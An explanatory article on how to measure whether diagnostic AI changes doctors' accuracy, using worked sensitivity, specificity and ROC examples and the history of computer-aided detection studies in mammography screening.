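# How to test whether AI assistance changes the accuracy of human diagnosis

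## Why an accurate AI may leave a doctor's accuracy unchanged

Diagnostic AI is software that uses medical data, such as an X-ray, a photograph of the retina or a written case history, to judge what disease a patient may have. In most current uses a doctor still makes the diagnosis, so the AI's output can help the patient only through what the doctor does with it. An AI can be right more often than the doctor without changing the doctor's accuracy. Computer-aided detection (CAD), which marks suspicious spots on an image for a reader to check, had a similarly disappointing effect on readers' accuracy once breast-screening clinics adopted it.

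Researchers have to test the person and the software together to learn whether an AI helps. But most radiology studies evaluate the software alone, according to the review *Human–AI interaction and collaboration in radiology* (2026).

### How researchers score a diagnosis

Measuring a doctor's accuracy requires a reference standard, which is a way of deciding what the patient really had, such as a biopsy or a panel of experts. Suppose 100 of 1,000 patients are ill, so the prevalence (the share of the group that has the disease) is 10%. A doctor flags 80 of the 100 ill patients and clears 855 of the 900 healthy ones. The doctor's sensitivity (the share of ill patients correctly flagged) is 80%, and the specificity (the share of healthy patients correctly cleared) is 95%. The doctor has flagged 125 people, 45 of them healthy. In a screening programme, those 125 would come back for further tests,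 giving a recall rate of 12.5%.

Recall rates vary a good deal in practice. *Over-detection and over-surveillance in breast screening* puts them at 10–12% per round in the United States, while organised European programmes generally aim for about 3–7%. *Finding the optimal recall rate in breast cancer screening* (van der Waal, Abbey and colleagues, 2026) reports a rate of 2.33% in the Netherlands.

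Prevalence affects how often an AI's flags are correct. In the Dutch study, about 7.8 in every 1,000 women were diagnosed with cancer within two years. An AI with 90% sensitivity and 95% specificity would flag about 7 of those women and about 50 healthy ones, so roughly seven in eight flags would be false. In the group with 10% prevalence, the same AI would flag 90 ill patients and 45 healthy ones per 1,000, so two in three flags would be correct. A doctor who has learned from experience that most flags are false has some reason to dismiss the next one.

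Sensitivity and specificity also depend on how suspicious a doctor must be before raising the alarm. Van der Waal and colleagues asked 21 screening radiologists to rate each mammogram, during their normal work, on a scale from −100 (no suspicion) to 100 (highest suspicion). Any point on that scale could serve as the cutoff for an alarm. A lower cutoff catches more cancers but also gives more healthy women a false alarm. The receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve plots the sensitivity at every cutoff against the share of healthy people who get a false alarm (1 minus the specificity). The area under the curve (AUC) summarizes it as one number, from 0.5 for pure guessing to 1 for perfect separation. The Dutch radiologists' AUC was 0.91, which means that if one woman with cancer and one without were picked at random, the radiologist would give the woman with cancer the higher score about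 91% of the time.

The ROC curve is useful in AI studies because it distinguishes better judgement from a greater readiness to call cases abnormal. If an AI only makes doctors readier to raise the alarm, they move along the same curve, finding more cancers but also raising more false alarms. The Dutch data suggest that calling one more mammogram in every hundred abnormal would find only about 0.29 more cancers per 1,000 examinations, or about 34 additional alarms per additional cancer. If the AI helps doctors distinguish ill patients from healthy ones, the whole curve rises and the AUC increases.

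The AUC does not depend on prevalence, as *The clinical meaning of the area under a receiver operating characteristic curve* (Parodi, Verda and colleagues, 2022) notes, but critics question its clinical use because it does not translate directly into how many patients a test classifies correctly. It averages over all cutoffs, while a doctor works at one. The FDA's *Clinical Performance Assessment* (2022), guidance for makers of CAD software, recommends an ROC-based measure for the main analysis and suggests adding sensitivity and specificity, both based on an explicit decision by the reader, such as recall or no recall.

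### The AI alone, the doctor alone, and the doctor using the AI

Each of these measures can describe the AI alone (standalone accuracy), the doctor without the AI (unaided reading), or the doctor who can see the AI's output (AI-assisted reading). News stories usually compare the AI alone with the doctor alone. In October 2026, for example, *Microsoft says its AI tool outperforms generalist doctors in complex diagnoses* (Revell, 2026) described a system more than twice as accurate as general physicians on complex cases. That comparison doesn't show how well the same physicians would do with the tool. The subject here is the difference between unaided and AI-assisted reading.

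*RareLens* (2026) tested a language-model system for rare diseases. The AI alone achieved full end-to-end success in 21.3% of cases, physicians using it in 10.0%, and unaided physicians in 0.8%. The AI helped physicians substantially, but they gained less than half of its advantage over unaided physicians.

Standalone accuracy can also describe a way of working that no clinic uses. *Artificial intelligence in breast cancer screening* (Sossavi, Roy and Molière, 2026) pooled studies of screening programmes but left out the results for AI with no human reader because they had no direct clinical counterpart.

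### A worked example

In the earlier example of 1,000 patients, the doctor working alone finds 80 of the 100 who are ill. The AI working alone finds 90, so it does better on a standalone test. The doctor then starts using the AI.

The AI flags 14 of the 20 ill patients whom the doctor would have missed. The doctor dismisses 12 of these flags as false alarms, which leaves a gain of 2 patients. The AI also fails to flag 4 ill patients whom the doctor would have caught alone. The missing flags reassure the doctor, who then misses 2 of these patients. The gain and the loss cancel out, so the doctor using the AI finds 80 patients, as before.

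| Ill patients | Number | Doctor alone finds | AI alone finds | Doctor using AI finds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Doctor and AI would both find | 76 | 76 | 76 | 76 |
| Only the AI would find | 14 | 0 | 14 | 2 |
| Only the doctor would find | 4 | 4 | 0 | 2 |
| Neither would find | 6 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Total | 100 | 80 | 90 | 80 |

Two rates drive the result. Call *a* the share of the AI's useful flags that the doctor accepts, and *d* the share of the doctor's own correct findings that the doctor drops when the AI shows no flag. The number of ill patients found is then

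80 + 14*a* − 4*d*

With *a* = 2/14 and *d* = 2/4, the doctor finds 80 with the AI's help. A doctor who copied the AI would find 90. A doctor who accepted every useful flag and dropped nothing would find 94, more than the doctor or the AI could find alone. Radiologists call this complementarity, and it is possible because people and software make partly different mistakes.

The formula also shows why a better algorithm may not solve the problem. Suppose an improved AI flags 18 of the doctor's 20 misses, which raises its standalone sensitivity to 94%. If the doctor still accepts only one useful flag in seven, the expected total rises from 80 to about 80.6. If the AI stays the same but the doctor dismisses 6 of its 14 useful flags rather than 12, the total rises to 86. A standalone test can't measure *a* or *d* because both describe the doctor's behaviour.

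If false flags from the AI led the doctor to call back 9 more of the 900 healthy patients, specificity would fall from 95% to 94%. The AI would have made the doctor slightly worse, but measuring only sensitivity would not show this.

The numbers are invented, but researchers have seen the pattern. *Third annual transplant AI symposium* summarizes a talk by Pranav Rajpurkar of Harvard Medical School about a randomized study of 227 radiologists reading chest X-rays. The AI had a higher AUC than 78% of them, but seeing its output did not improve their performance on average. Rajpurkar's team attributed this to radiologists giving the AI's output too little weight. The radiologists did better with the AI when they were unsure and it was confident, and worse when it was uncertain. An average effect of zero can therefore include gains on some cases and losses on others.

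Goldsmith-Pinkham (2026), in *Human-AI Collaboration in Radiology*, followed nearly 400 radiologists in their ordinary work while a hospital system introduced an AI for detecting pulmonary embolism, a blood clot in the lung. They rejected 30% of its positive flags at first and 12% by the second year. Some radiologists rejected half, and others accepted nearly all. The rejection rate in the example, 12 out of 14, is much higher, but the two figures are not strictly comparable because the hospital's 30% includes flags that deserved rejection.

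Null results are not the rule. *The Effect of LLM Assistance on Diagnostic Accuracy* (Feuerriegel, 2025) lists a meta-analysis of 15 studies with 498 physicians, in which help from large language models raised accuracy by about a fifth of a standard deviation (95% confidence interval 0.12 to 0.29), a small but fairly consistent gain. A broader meta-analysis of 106 studies, which *RareLens* cites, found that people and AI together were on average less accurate than the better of the two alone, particularly where the AI was the better one. These findings are compatible because they use different baselines. A doctor can be more accurate with AI than without it and still be less accurate than the AI alone.

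### Where the AI enters the reading

The effect may also depend on when the doctor sees the AI's output. In second-look use, the doctor first interprets the image unaided, then sees the AI's marks and may revise. Many approved products work this way, according to *The Future of Breast Cancer Diagnosis in Japan with AI and Ultrasonography*. Because the doctor has already formed an opinion, the marks mostly give them a chance to catch something they missed.

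In concurrent use, the doctor can see the AI's output from the start. This can save time and draw attention to the right area, but the doctor may never form an independent view and may pay less attention to unmarked areas. Cases like the two dropped patients in the worked example are probably more likely in concurrent use. The FDA says a reader's performance may also change with the number, size and shape of the marks, and with what the reader knows about the abnormalities the software can mark.

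Whether clinicians get the AI's opinion before or after forming their own does not always make much difference. In the randomized trial *From Tool to Teammate*, clinicians used a language model built for collaboration as either a first or a second opinion. Those who had the AI first scored 9.9 percentage points higher than clinicians using conventional resources, and those who had it second scored 6.8 points higher. The 3-point gap between the two AI groups could easily have been chance.

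In triage, the software sorts cases before any doctor reads them. Some versions clear the lowest-risk mammograms with no human reading, while others assign each mammogram to one radiologist or two. Across the triage studies that Sossavi and colleagues pooled, cancer detection held steady, recalls fell by 11%, and radiologists had 44–70% fewer initial readings to do. These figures are encouraging, but most of the studies simulated the new workflow on old screening records. Such simulations reuse decisions that radiologists made at the time without the AI, so they cannot capture any influence of the AI on the radiologists' judgement.

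The term "second reader" is confusing because it is used in different ways. In the FDA's guidance, it refers to second-look use. In many European programmes, where two radiologists read every mammogram, an AI "independent second reader" is one that replaces one of the two human readings. The remaining radiologist need not see the AI's output before deciding.

### An eye-disease study with all three measurements

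*AI Workflow, External Validation, and Development in Eye Disease Diagnosis* (Chen, Keenan and colleagues, 2025) reports a test of AI assistance in diagnosing age-related macular degeneration, a leading cause of vision loss. The participants were 13 retina specialists and 11 other ophthalmologists from 12 institutions. Each clinician graded photographs of both eyes from 240 patients, 40 at each of six severity levels. Expert graders at a specialist reading centre had already supplied the reference standard.

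Every clinician graded every patient twice, once unaided and once with an AI model called DeepSeeNet. In the first two rounds, each clinician graded half the patients with the AI and half without. The team swapped the conditions after a one-month washout, a gap meant to let clinicians forget the cases. The team also shuffled the cases and changed their identifiers.

The main outcome was the F1 score, which combines sensitivity with precision (the share of positive calls that are correct) and is high only when both are high. On a scale of 0 to 100, the clinicians' mean score for overall severity rose from 37.71 unaided to 45.52 with the AI, and 23 of the 24 clinicians improved. In the first round, the AI also cut about 10 seconds from the average of 40 seconds per patient, and it still saved some time in later rounds as the clinicians gained practice.

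With assistance, the clinicians closed most of the gap with DeepSeeNet, but the software alone still scored higher than 19 of the 24. For late-stage disease, however, 18 of the 24 assisted clinicians beat the AI. Their advantage there seems to have come mainly from their own skill, because scores rose only from 56.98 to 61.26 with assistance, a difference that could have been due to chance.

The AI's lead may be overstated. The 240 patients came from DeepSeeNet's own test set, drawn from the same long-running study as its training images, and the team acknowledges that this may have inflated its performance. They also describe the AI-only score as a reference point, not directly comparable with the clinicians' results. The sample had equal numbers at each severity level, unlike the patients in a clinic, and this affects F1 because precision changes with prevalence. The comparison of the same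 clinicians with and without the AI is more reliable, since each served as their own control on the same patients.

### Four families of study

Researchers use four main types of study to measure the difference between unaided and AI-assisted reading. In a reader study, several clinicians interpret the same stored cases with and without the AI, as in the eye-disease study. A simulation-based trial randomly assigns clinicians to work on written or acted cases with or without the AI. A randomized trial in routine care randomly assigns real patients, clinicians or clinics to get the AI or not, then compares what happens to the patients. In a stepped-wedge trial, every site starts without the AI and switches to it at a randomly assigned time.

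## How CAD in mammography went from approval to disappointment

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) approved CAD for mammography in 1998. The software, R2 Technology's ImageChecker, was designed for second-look use.

Clinics adopted CAD slowly until insurers paid for it. In 2001 radiologists used it on fewer than 5% of American screening mammograms. That year Congress voted to make Medicare, the public insurance programme for older Americans, cover CAD (Yee, 2011, *CAD ineffective for detecting more breast cancer, study shows*). Medicare raised its payment in 2002. By 2008 radiologists were using CAD on 74% of screening mammograms in the Medicare population, according to *Diagnostic Accuracy of Digital Screening Mammography With and Without Computer-Aided Detection* (Lehman, Wellman and colleagues, 2015).

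Payment explains only part of CAD's spread. The Hospitalist's *Benefit of Second "Pair of Eyes" Small* quotes a 2011 editorial in which Donald Berry, a biostatistician at MD Anderson Cancer Center, noted that manufacturers built CAD into digital mammography machines and that radiologists found the marks comforting. A radiologist sued for malpractice over a missed cancer might also point out in defense that CAD had not marked it.

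### What the early evidence measured

The evidence behind the approval came mostly from selected mammograms. Researchers ran the software on films of known cancers and counted how many it marked, which measures only its standalone accuracy.

According to CancerNetwork, doctors at the Elizabeth Wende Breast Clinic in Rochester, New York, estimated that the clinic's radiologists would have found 16% more cancers if they had acted on the areas that CAD marked. In the formula from the earlier worked example, this assumes that the doctor accepts every useful flag and drops nothing. It also leaves out the many healthy women who would have been sent for further tests, since radiologists cannot tell in advance which marks are useful.

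When some researchers tested radiologists with the software, the results were less impressive. In *Comparison of standard and double reading and computer-aided detection*, 19 radiologists read 120 sets of films. Thirty-one sets came from women who had a negative screening but were diagnosed with cancer before the next round, known as an interval cancer. With CAD, the radiologists' sensitivity rose from 32.2% to 42.1%, but their false alarm rate among the other women also rose, from 16.9% to 23.9%. A standard model of the ROC curve treats readers' suspicion as two bell curves of equal width, one for healthy women and one for women with cancer. On that model, the curves were 0.50 standard deviations apart without CAD and 0.51 with it. So nearly all of the gain in sensitivity came from the radiologists being more willing to recall women, which they could have done without the software.

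Taylor, Champness and colleagues (2005) ran two experiments for a British assessment, *Impact of computer-aided detection prompts*. In the first, they found that CAD's marks had no significant effect on readers' sensitivity or specificity. They did not recommend CAD for the national screening programme, but they said the marks might have an effect in routine use that an experiment would not detect.

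### Reading alone, then reading with CAD

Other researchers tested CAD in working clinics with a sequential design, in which radiologists used it as a second look and recorded their decision both before and after seeing its marks. The effect of CAD is the difference between the two decisions.

The best-known of these studies, by Timothy Freer and colleagues in Plano, Texas, covered 12,860 women. CancerNetwork reported that CAD improved cancer detection by 20%. In *Screening mammograms* (2006), radiologists reading 21,349 mammograms found 105 cancers on their own and 8 more after seeing CAD's marks, a gain of 7.6%. The recall rate rose to 10.8%. CAD marked 86 of the 113 cancers and missed 27 that the radiologists had already found. It was less sensitive than the radiologists but still helped them, because it marked some cancers they had missed.

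A 2005 British study by Khoo, Taylor and Given-Wilson added a comparison with double reading, the usual practice in Europe. Among 6,111 women, CAD raised the sensitivity of a single reader by 1.3%, while a second human reader raised it by 8.2%. Both gains amount to few cancers, because 6,111 women would have about 50 at the detection rate of 8 per 1,000 found in a later British trial. CAD would then have helped find roughly one more cancer, and the second reader about four more.

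Like the eye-disease study described earlier, the sequential design has the strength that each radiologist serves as their own control on the same images. But it is much better at finding gains than losses. Radiologists record their unaided decisions before the marks appear, so if the rules allow marks to add recalls but not cancel them, the number of cancers found cannot go down. The design cannot detect cancers that radiologists miss because they rely on CAD but would have caught in an ordinary session without it. Radiologists who know they will get a second look may also read less carefully the first time, which would make the gain look bigger than it is.

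### The 2007 study of American clinics

Joshua Fenton, a family physician at the University of California, Davis, and colleagues studied what happened when clinics started using CAD. Their 2007 paper in the *New England Journal of Medicine* covered 429,345 mammograms at 43 facilities in three states from 1998 to 2002. Seven of the facilities adopted CAD during that time.

After the seven clinics adopted CAD, specificity fell from 90.2% to 87.2%, the recall rate rose from 10.1% to 13.2%, and the biopsy rate rose by about a fifth. Sensitivity rose from 80.4% to 84.0%, a change that could easily have been chance, and the number of cancers found barely changed, from 4.15 to 4.20 per 1,000 mammograms. Fenton's team estimated that for each additional cancer found with CAD, clinics would recall about 157 more women and perform biopsies on 15 of them.

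The evidence on false alarms is solid, but the evidence on cancers is much weaker. There were only 156 cancers among women screened with CAD, and the 95% confidence interval for the detection rate after adoption ran from 3.51 to 4.98 per 1,000. The top of that range is 20% above the earlier rate, so the study could not quite rule out the gain that Freer had reported. The team calculated that measuring the effect on sensitivity properly would take about 750,000 mammograms, half of them read with CAD.

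*NEJM study pans CAD, draws attention and criticism* (Ridley, 2007) collected the immediate objections of CAD's supporters. Andy Smith of Hologic, which by then owned R2, argued that the women at clinics with and without CAD differed too much to compare. Stamatia Destounis, a radiologist at the Rochester clinic, said that the radiologists using CAD were less experienced and the women they screened were at lower risk. Both differences were real, but they matter less when the seven clinics that adopted CAD are compared with themselves before adoption, because their patients and radiologists changed little. Imaging Technology News complained that the software was nearly ten years old. Fenton answered the charge that radiologists were still learning to use CAD by noting that the clinics had used it for 18 months on average and that leaving out the first three months made little difference.

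The critics had a stronger argument about the type of cancer CAD found. After the seven clinics adopted CAD, the share of detected cancers that were ductal carcinoma in situ (DCIS) rose from 28.1% to 37.4%. DCIS consists of abnormal cells that have not spread beyond the milk ducts, and it often shows up as calcium deposits, which CAD is good at marking. Stephen Feig, a radiologist at the University of California, Irvine, said that most DCIS found by mammography would become invasive, which would mean that CAD was catching cancer earlier. Fenton replied that many of these tumours may grow too slowly ever to harm the woman, or would be found at a later screening anyway.

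Fenton's team studied CAD again in 163,099 Medicare patients, as Yee reports in *Breast CAD's effectiveness questioned again in new study*. Women at sites with CAD had 17% higher odds of a DCIS diagnosis and about the same rate of invasive cancer. Their odds of a stage I invasive cancer were slightly higher (odds ratio 1.06) and their odds of a later-stage one slightly lower (0.92). The shift toward stage I would be expected if CAD brought some diagnoses forward, so it is some evidence for CAD, though other differences between the sites could also explain it. Women at CAD sites also had more follow-up imaging and more biopsies.

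### Two studies in CAD's favour

Charlotte Radiology, a practice in North Carolina, had two radiologists read every screening mammogram until 2003 and then switched to one radiologist with CAD. Matthew Gromet, who ran its breast imaging, compared 112,413 mammograms from before the switch with 118,808 from after it. Diagnostic Imaging's *Breast screening trial favors computer-aided detection* (2008) gives the results. The last column below is calculated from the other figures.

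| Reading | Recall rate | Sensitivity | Cancers found per 1,000 | Known cancers missed per 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First of two radiologists | 10.2% | 81.4% | 4.12 | 0.94 |
| Both radiologists | 11.9% | 88.0% | 4.46 | 0.61 |
| One radiologist with CAD | 10.6% | 90.4% | 4.20 | 0.45 |

CAD seems to raise a single radiologist's sensitivity by 9 percentage points. But radiologists using CAD found only 0.08 more cancers per 1,000 than the first reader in double reading found alone, so nearly all of the improvement comes from a drop in known misses. In double reading, the second reader catches some of the first reader's misses, which then count against the first. A radiologist using CAD had no second reader, so a missed cancer was counted only if it came to light during follow-up. The comparison with a single reader therefore overstates CAD's benefit. Compared with double reading, CAD did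 respectably, with fewer recalls and slightly fewer cancers found.

The strongest evidence for CAD is a British randomized trial called CADET II, reported in *Single reading with computer-aided detection for screening mammography* (2008). Fiona Gilbert of the University of Aberdeen and colleagues randomly assigned 31,057 women to double reading, to single reading with CAD, or to both, in the ratio 1:1:28. Because almost every woman had her mammogram read both ways, the team could compare the two methods on the same films.

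Double reading found 199 of 227 cancers, and single reading with CAD found 198. If the 227 were all the cancers that either method detected, as the account in NEJM Clinician indicates, then both methods found 170, only double reading found another 29, and only single reading with CAD found the other 28. The recall rate was 3.9% with CAD and 3.4% with double reading, which would mean about 140 extra recalls with CAD among the 28,204 women analysed.

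The result was useful for Britain, since one radiologist with a computer could apparently do the work of two. Its meaning was less clear for the United States, where one radiologist usually reads alone. Gilbert, quoted in Cancer Research UK's *Mammograms read by computers will boost cancer detection and reduce doctors workload* (2008), expected CAD to improve detection wherever only a single reader worked. The reasoning is that two readers do better than one, and one reader with CAD does as well as two, so one reader with CAD must do better than one without. That may be right, but the trial had no group with one unaided reader, so the conclusion relies on other studies for the advantage of double reading. It also fits poorly with the earlier British study, in which a second reader helped far more than CAD did.

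### A larger study, and a quarrel over sensitivity

In 2011 Fenton's team published a much larger comparison, of 1.6 million film mammograms from 684,956 women at 90 facilities, 25 of which had adopted CAD. The harm now looked smaller. At the facilities that adopted CAD, specificity fell from 91.9% to 91.4%, recalls rose from 8.4% to 8.9%, and sensitivity did not change, according to NEJM Clinician. Yee reports that the number of cancers found fell from 3.6 to 3.2 per 1,000. But after the team adjusted for patients' characteristics and the year, the odds of finding a cancer were the same with CAD as without it. The raw fall probably reflects changes in who came for screening and when, which can distort before-and-after comparisons.

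Levman (2013), in *Test Sensitivity in the Computer-Aided Detection of Breast Cancer*, raised a different objection, that sensitivity can hide a benefit when researchers compare separate groups of women. Suppose a clinic finds 800 cancers a year by screening, and another 200 women a year learn that they have cancer after a clear mammogram. Its measured sensitivity is 800 out of 1,000, or 80%. The clinic then adopts CAD and finds 100 more cancers a year, all of which it would otherwise have found at a later screening. Its measured sensitivity rises only to 900 out of 1,100, or 81.8%.

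The clinic now finds 12.5% more cancers, but its measured sensitivity has risen by less than 2 points. Before CAD, the clinic counted those 100 women as healthy because nobody knew they had cancer. If it had known, its original sensitivity would have been 800 out of 1,100, or 72.7%.

The argument is correct and applies to Fenton's studies. Levman's conclusion that CAD was helping goes too far, because the example shows only that a benefit could be hidden. Levman proposed comparing the number of cancers found per 1,000 women in the first round after adoption. The closest comparison in Fenton's data is the change from 4.15 to 4.20 in the 2007 study, which has a wide margin of error. Later rounds are harder to interpret, because a method that finds cancers early leaves fewer to find the next time.

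### The 2015 comparison

Lehman and colleagues tried to answer several of the complaints together. They used digital mammograms rather than film, and a large sample, with 495,818 mammograms read with CAD and 129,807 without it. The readings were done between 2003 and 2009 by 271 radiologists at 66 American facilities. They followed each woman for a year or until her next screening.

Sensitivity was 85.3% with CAD and 87.3% without it, a difference that could be due to chance. Specificity was 91.6% with CAD and 91.4% without. Radiologists found 4.1 cancers per 1,000 mammograms either way. Interval cancers, which should become rarer if CAD catches tumours earlier, were no rarer with it, at 0.76 per 1,000 mammograms compared with 0.62 without. Leaving out each radiologist's first year with CAD did not change the results. The only clear difference was again in DCIS, where radiologists found 1.2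 cases per 1,000 mammograms with CAD and 0.9 without.

The most worrying result came from 107 radiologists who read some mammograms with CAD and some without. Their sensitivity was 83.3% with CAD and 89.6% without it. Comparing radiologists with themselves removes differences in skill, which had been a standing objection to Fenton's work. But most of these radiologists rarely worked without CAD (the median radiologist used it on 93% of mammograms), and they read with and without it at different sites, so the women differed too. The confidence interval for the odds ratio ran from 0.29 to 0.97, and its upper end was close to 1, which would mean no effect. The team advised caution about this result.

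The groups also differed in how often women were screened. In the CAD group 73% of mammograms came a year after the previous one, against 57.5% in the other group. Frequent screening lowers measured sensitivity, because it leaves mostly small or fast-growing tumours to find. In Fenton's 2007 data, sensitivity was 77.3% for women screened about a year earlier and 88.2% for those screened about two years earlier. Lehman and colleagues adjusted for this, but they could not adjust for factors missing from the records, such as any tendency of clinics to use CAD on harder cases. The study therefore makes a large benefit unlikely, but is weaker evidence that CAD did harm.

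Even so, the United States was spending more than $400 million a year on CAD. In an editorial published with the study, Fenton argued that Medicare should stop paying for it (Imaging Technology News, 2015).

### One useful mark among thousands

False marks help explain why CAD does so little for radiologists even though it marks most cancers. Lehman and colleagues calculated the effect using the most hopeful estimate, a 20% gain in sensitivity. Radiologists alone find 4 or 5 cancers per 1,000 women, so a 20% gain would add about one. To help find that extra cancer, CAD would put 2,000 to 4,000 false marks on those 1,000 mammograms, or two to four on each.

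The other true marks fall on cancers that the radiologist has already seen. So a radiologist who reads 2,000 mammograms a year would see about two marks a year that could improve a diagnosis, among 4,000 to 8,000 that look the same on the screen but could only do harm.

Acting on marks more often would not solve the problem. If radiologists recalled a woman for just one in every hundred false marks, they would make as many as 20 to 40 extra recalls per 1,000 women, on top of the roughly 90 that American radiologists in the study already made. In practice, a radiologist has to dismiss almost every mark, sometimes including one that points to a cancer. This problem came from the number of false marks rather than from computer assistance itself. The hypothetical screening AI described earlier would produce about 50 false marks per 1,000 women instead of thousands.

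### Cancers that CAD left unmarked

Stephen Taplin, then at Group Health Cooperative in Seattle, and colleagues found a way CAD could make radiologists worse. Patient Care's *For Mammogram's Meaning, Radiologists Reign Over Computer* reports that 19 radiologists read the same 341 mammograms twice, six months apart, once with CAD and once without. Overall sensitivity for cancers diagnosed within a year was similar, at 62% with CAD and 63.2% without.

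The team then separated the visible lesions that CAD had marked from those it had not. The radiologists caught 82.7% of the marked cancers without CAD and 83.1% with it, which is almost no difference. They caught 37.4% of the unmarked cancers without CAD and only 30.1% with it, a relative drop of about one fifth. Both figures are low because unmarked cancers are harder to see, but that cannot explain the drop, since the same radiologists read the same films in both conditions.

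Taplin thought the radiologists might have been deferring to the software. Some deference is reasonable, because if CAD marks three cancers in four, an unmarked spot is less likely to be cancer. The mistake is to give the missing mark too much weight, or to count it against a lesion the radiologist has already judged suspicious. Carl D'Orsi, a co-author of the 2007 study who had also advised R2 and held shares in it, told radiologists never to drop a concern because CAD had failed to mark it. Wendie Berg of the University of Pittsburgh worried that they had grown complacent about subtle masses, which CAD marks less reliably than calcium deposits. Yee reports Berg's comments in *Breast CAD specialists respond to JNCI study*, along with another specialist's complaint about radiologists who look at the marks before the images.

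These remarks amount to a defence of CAD, since they blame the way people used it, but an evaluation has to measure that use too.

### Which lessons follow

Researchers should compare the assisted reader with a reader who works alone and expects no second look. Sequential studies lacked such a reader, so they were poor at detecting the losses that Taplin found. Researchers should also report results separately for cancers that the AI flagged and cancers that it missed. Taplin's overall figures barely changed with CAD, and the loss on unmarked cancers appeared only when the team separated them from the marked ones.

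The disputes over Gromet's and Fenton's figures show that sensitivity is hard to interpret on its own when the groups being compared include different women or different numbers of readers. Reporting cancers found, recalls and interval cancers as well makes it less likely that one misleading denominator will determine the conclusion. Because cancer is rare in screening, a study also needs hundreds of thousands of mammograms or a design that gets more information from each one, as CADET II did by having most films read both by two readers and by one reader with CAD.

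Laboratory studies can still be useful, even though readers behave differently in a laboratory and see far more disease there. Two such studies, Taplin's and that of Taylor and colleagues, found little or no overall benefit from CAD years before Lehman's team did. The early optimism came from counting CAD marks on selected films and from sequential studies in clinics.

CAD's history does not settle whether newer AI helps. Newer AI works differently and raises fewer false alarms, and researchers have tested it in randomized trials such as MASAI in Sweden. The American authorities paid for CAD without waiting for such trials, and its record is a reason to run them before paying for newer software.

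Finally, the researchers were often asking different questions. Gilbert's team asked whether a computer could replace the second of two readers, and Lehman's asked whether American radiologists found more cancer with a computer than without one. A British screening service could therefore reasonably adopt CAD based on Gilbert's result while an American insurer refused to pay for it based on Lehman's.

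## Stating the question before choosing a design

A study team can avoid the confusion that surrounded CAD by writing down its estimand, the exact effect it sets out to estimate, before anyone sees the data. The team has to decide which clinicians will use the AI, on which patients, and at what point in the reading. It also has to decide what the AI will be compared with, which outcome is primary, and how large a difference would matter.

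A complete question might be whether general radiologists who read screening mammograms alone find more cancers per 1,000 women when they can see an AI's marks from the start of each reading than when they have no AI, while recalling no more than one extra woman in every 100. A study of breast specialists, of women with symptoms, or of marks that appear only after a first look would address a different question.

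### Clinicians, patients and mode of use

The FDA recommends choosing readers who resemble the software's future users, and cases from the patients it is meant for. Because disease is rare in screening, the agency also accepts enriched case sets, which contain far more disease than a clinic would see, and "stress tests" with unusually hard cases. Both can change how readers behave. The agency advises against picking cases according to how the software performs on them, because a set full of cancers that the AI catches and doctors miss would make almost any tool look helpful.

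The design also depends on the mode of use. Researchers can test second-look use in a single session, as the sequential studies of CAD did, but concurrent use requires a separate session without the AI, because a reader who has seen the output can no longer give an unaided reading. A good result for second-look use does not establish that concurrent use works.

### What the comparison group has

Suppose a radiologist using an AI finds 88 of every 100 cancers. Suppose also that every method raises the same number of false alarms. These figures are invented.

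| Comparison group | Cancers found per 100 | Difference with AI-assisted radiologist | Who needs the answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| One unaided radiologist | 80 | +8 | A clinic where one radiologist reads each mammogram |
| Two unaided radiologists | 88 | 0 | A programme that wants to save a reading |
| The AI alone | 91 | −3 | Anyone asking whether the radiologist improves on the AI |

A clinician using the tool is more accurate than one unaided reader, as accurate as two, and less accurate than the AI alone. A manufacturer would naturally advertise the gain of 8. The FDA generally considers the unaided reader the most relevant control. For second-look software it also accepts double reading by two clinicians, the control that CADET II used. Including the AI alone takes little extra work, since researchers need only run the software on the same cases.

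The comparison group should otherwise work as clinicians normally do. Taking away their reference books or search tools would make the AI look more useful than it is. If some of them use AI on their own, it would look less useful than it is. *Rethinking clinical trials for medical AI with dynamic deployments of adaptive systems* (Rosenthal, Beecy and Sabuncu, 2025) cites a survey of 1,000 British doctors in which 20% said they used generative AI in their practice. Researchers therefore need to ask the comparison group what tools they used.

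### Why sensitivity and specificity belong together

The doctor in the earlier example finds 80 of 100 ill patients and raises 45 false alarms among 900 healthy ones. Suppose the AI does not improve this doctor's ability to tell the two groups apart, and only makes the doctor more willing to diagnose illness, so that false alarms double to 90.

In the model with two bell curves of equal width, lowering the cutoff raises sensitivity. Working alone, the doctor flags 5% of healthy patients and 80% of ill patients, so the cutoff is 1.645 standard deviations above the centre of the healthy curve and 0.842 below the centre of the ill curve. The two centres are therefore about 2.49 apart. To flag 10% of healthy patients, the doctor lowers the cutoff to 1.282 above the healthy centre. The cutoff is then about 1.205 below the ill centre, and the doctor flags 88.6% of ill patients.

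| Reading | Sensitivity | Specificity | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Doctor alone | 80% | 95% | 0.96 |
| AI makes the doctor flag more cases | 89% | 90% | 0.96 |
| AI helps the doctor tell ill from healthy | 89% | 95% | 0.98 |

Researchers who report only sensitivity cannot distinguish the last two rows. In the middle row, the doctor has moved along an unchanged ROC curve.

Moving along the curve isn't always bad. If the doctor had been too reluctant to diagnose disease, finding 9 more ill patients might justify 45 more false alarms, or about 5 for each extra patient found. The number of false alarms per extra patient rises when the disease is rarer. In screening, with 8 cancers per 1,000 women, the same shift would produce about 72 false alarms for each extra cancer found.

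The AUC alone has the opposite weakness, because readers may rate their suspicion more accurately with an AI and still recall the same women. The FDA suggests that readers first make a yes-or-no decision and then give a rating consistent with it, so that one reading supplies both measures. It also says researchers should fix the primary outcome before they begin. A team that chooses among sensitivity, specificity and AUC after seeing the results has three chances to find an improvement by luck. One workable rule is to require a gain in sensitivity and, in the same study, rule out more than a small loss of specificity.

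### How large a difference would matter

To show that an AI makes readers more accurate, researchers test for superiority. They estimate how much more accurate assisted readers are than the comparison group, and check whether the whole 95% confidence interval lies above zero.

If a programme plans to replace the second of two radiologists with AI, equal accuracy is enough, because the number of human readings would halve. Its researchers would therefore test for non-inferiority rather than superiority. They fix a margin in advance, say a loss of 4 percentage points, and check that the whole confidence interval for the difference in accuracy lies above −4. Equivalence is stricter, because the interval must lie between −4 and +4. It suits a team checking that an updated AI neither raises nor lowers accuracy by more than the margin. A superiority test that finds no significant difference does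 not establish non-inferiority or equivalence, since a small study can miss even a large difference.

Suppose a trial compares one radiologist using a weaker AI with two unaided radiologists. Each group has 400 cancers. The pair find 352, or 88%, and the radiologist with the AI finds 336, or 84%. The difference is −4 percentage points, with a 95% confidence interval from −8.8 to +0.8.

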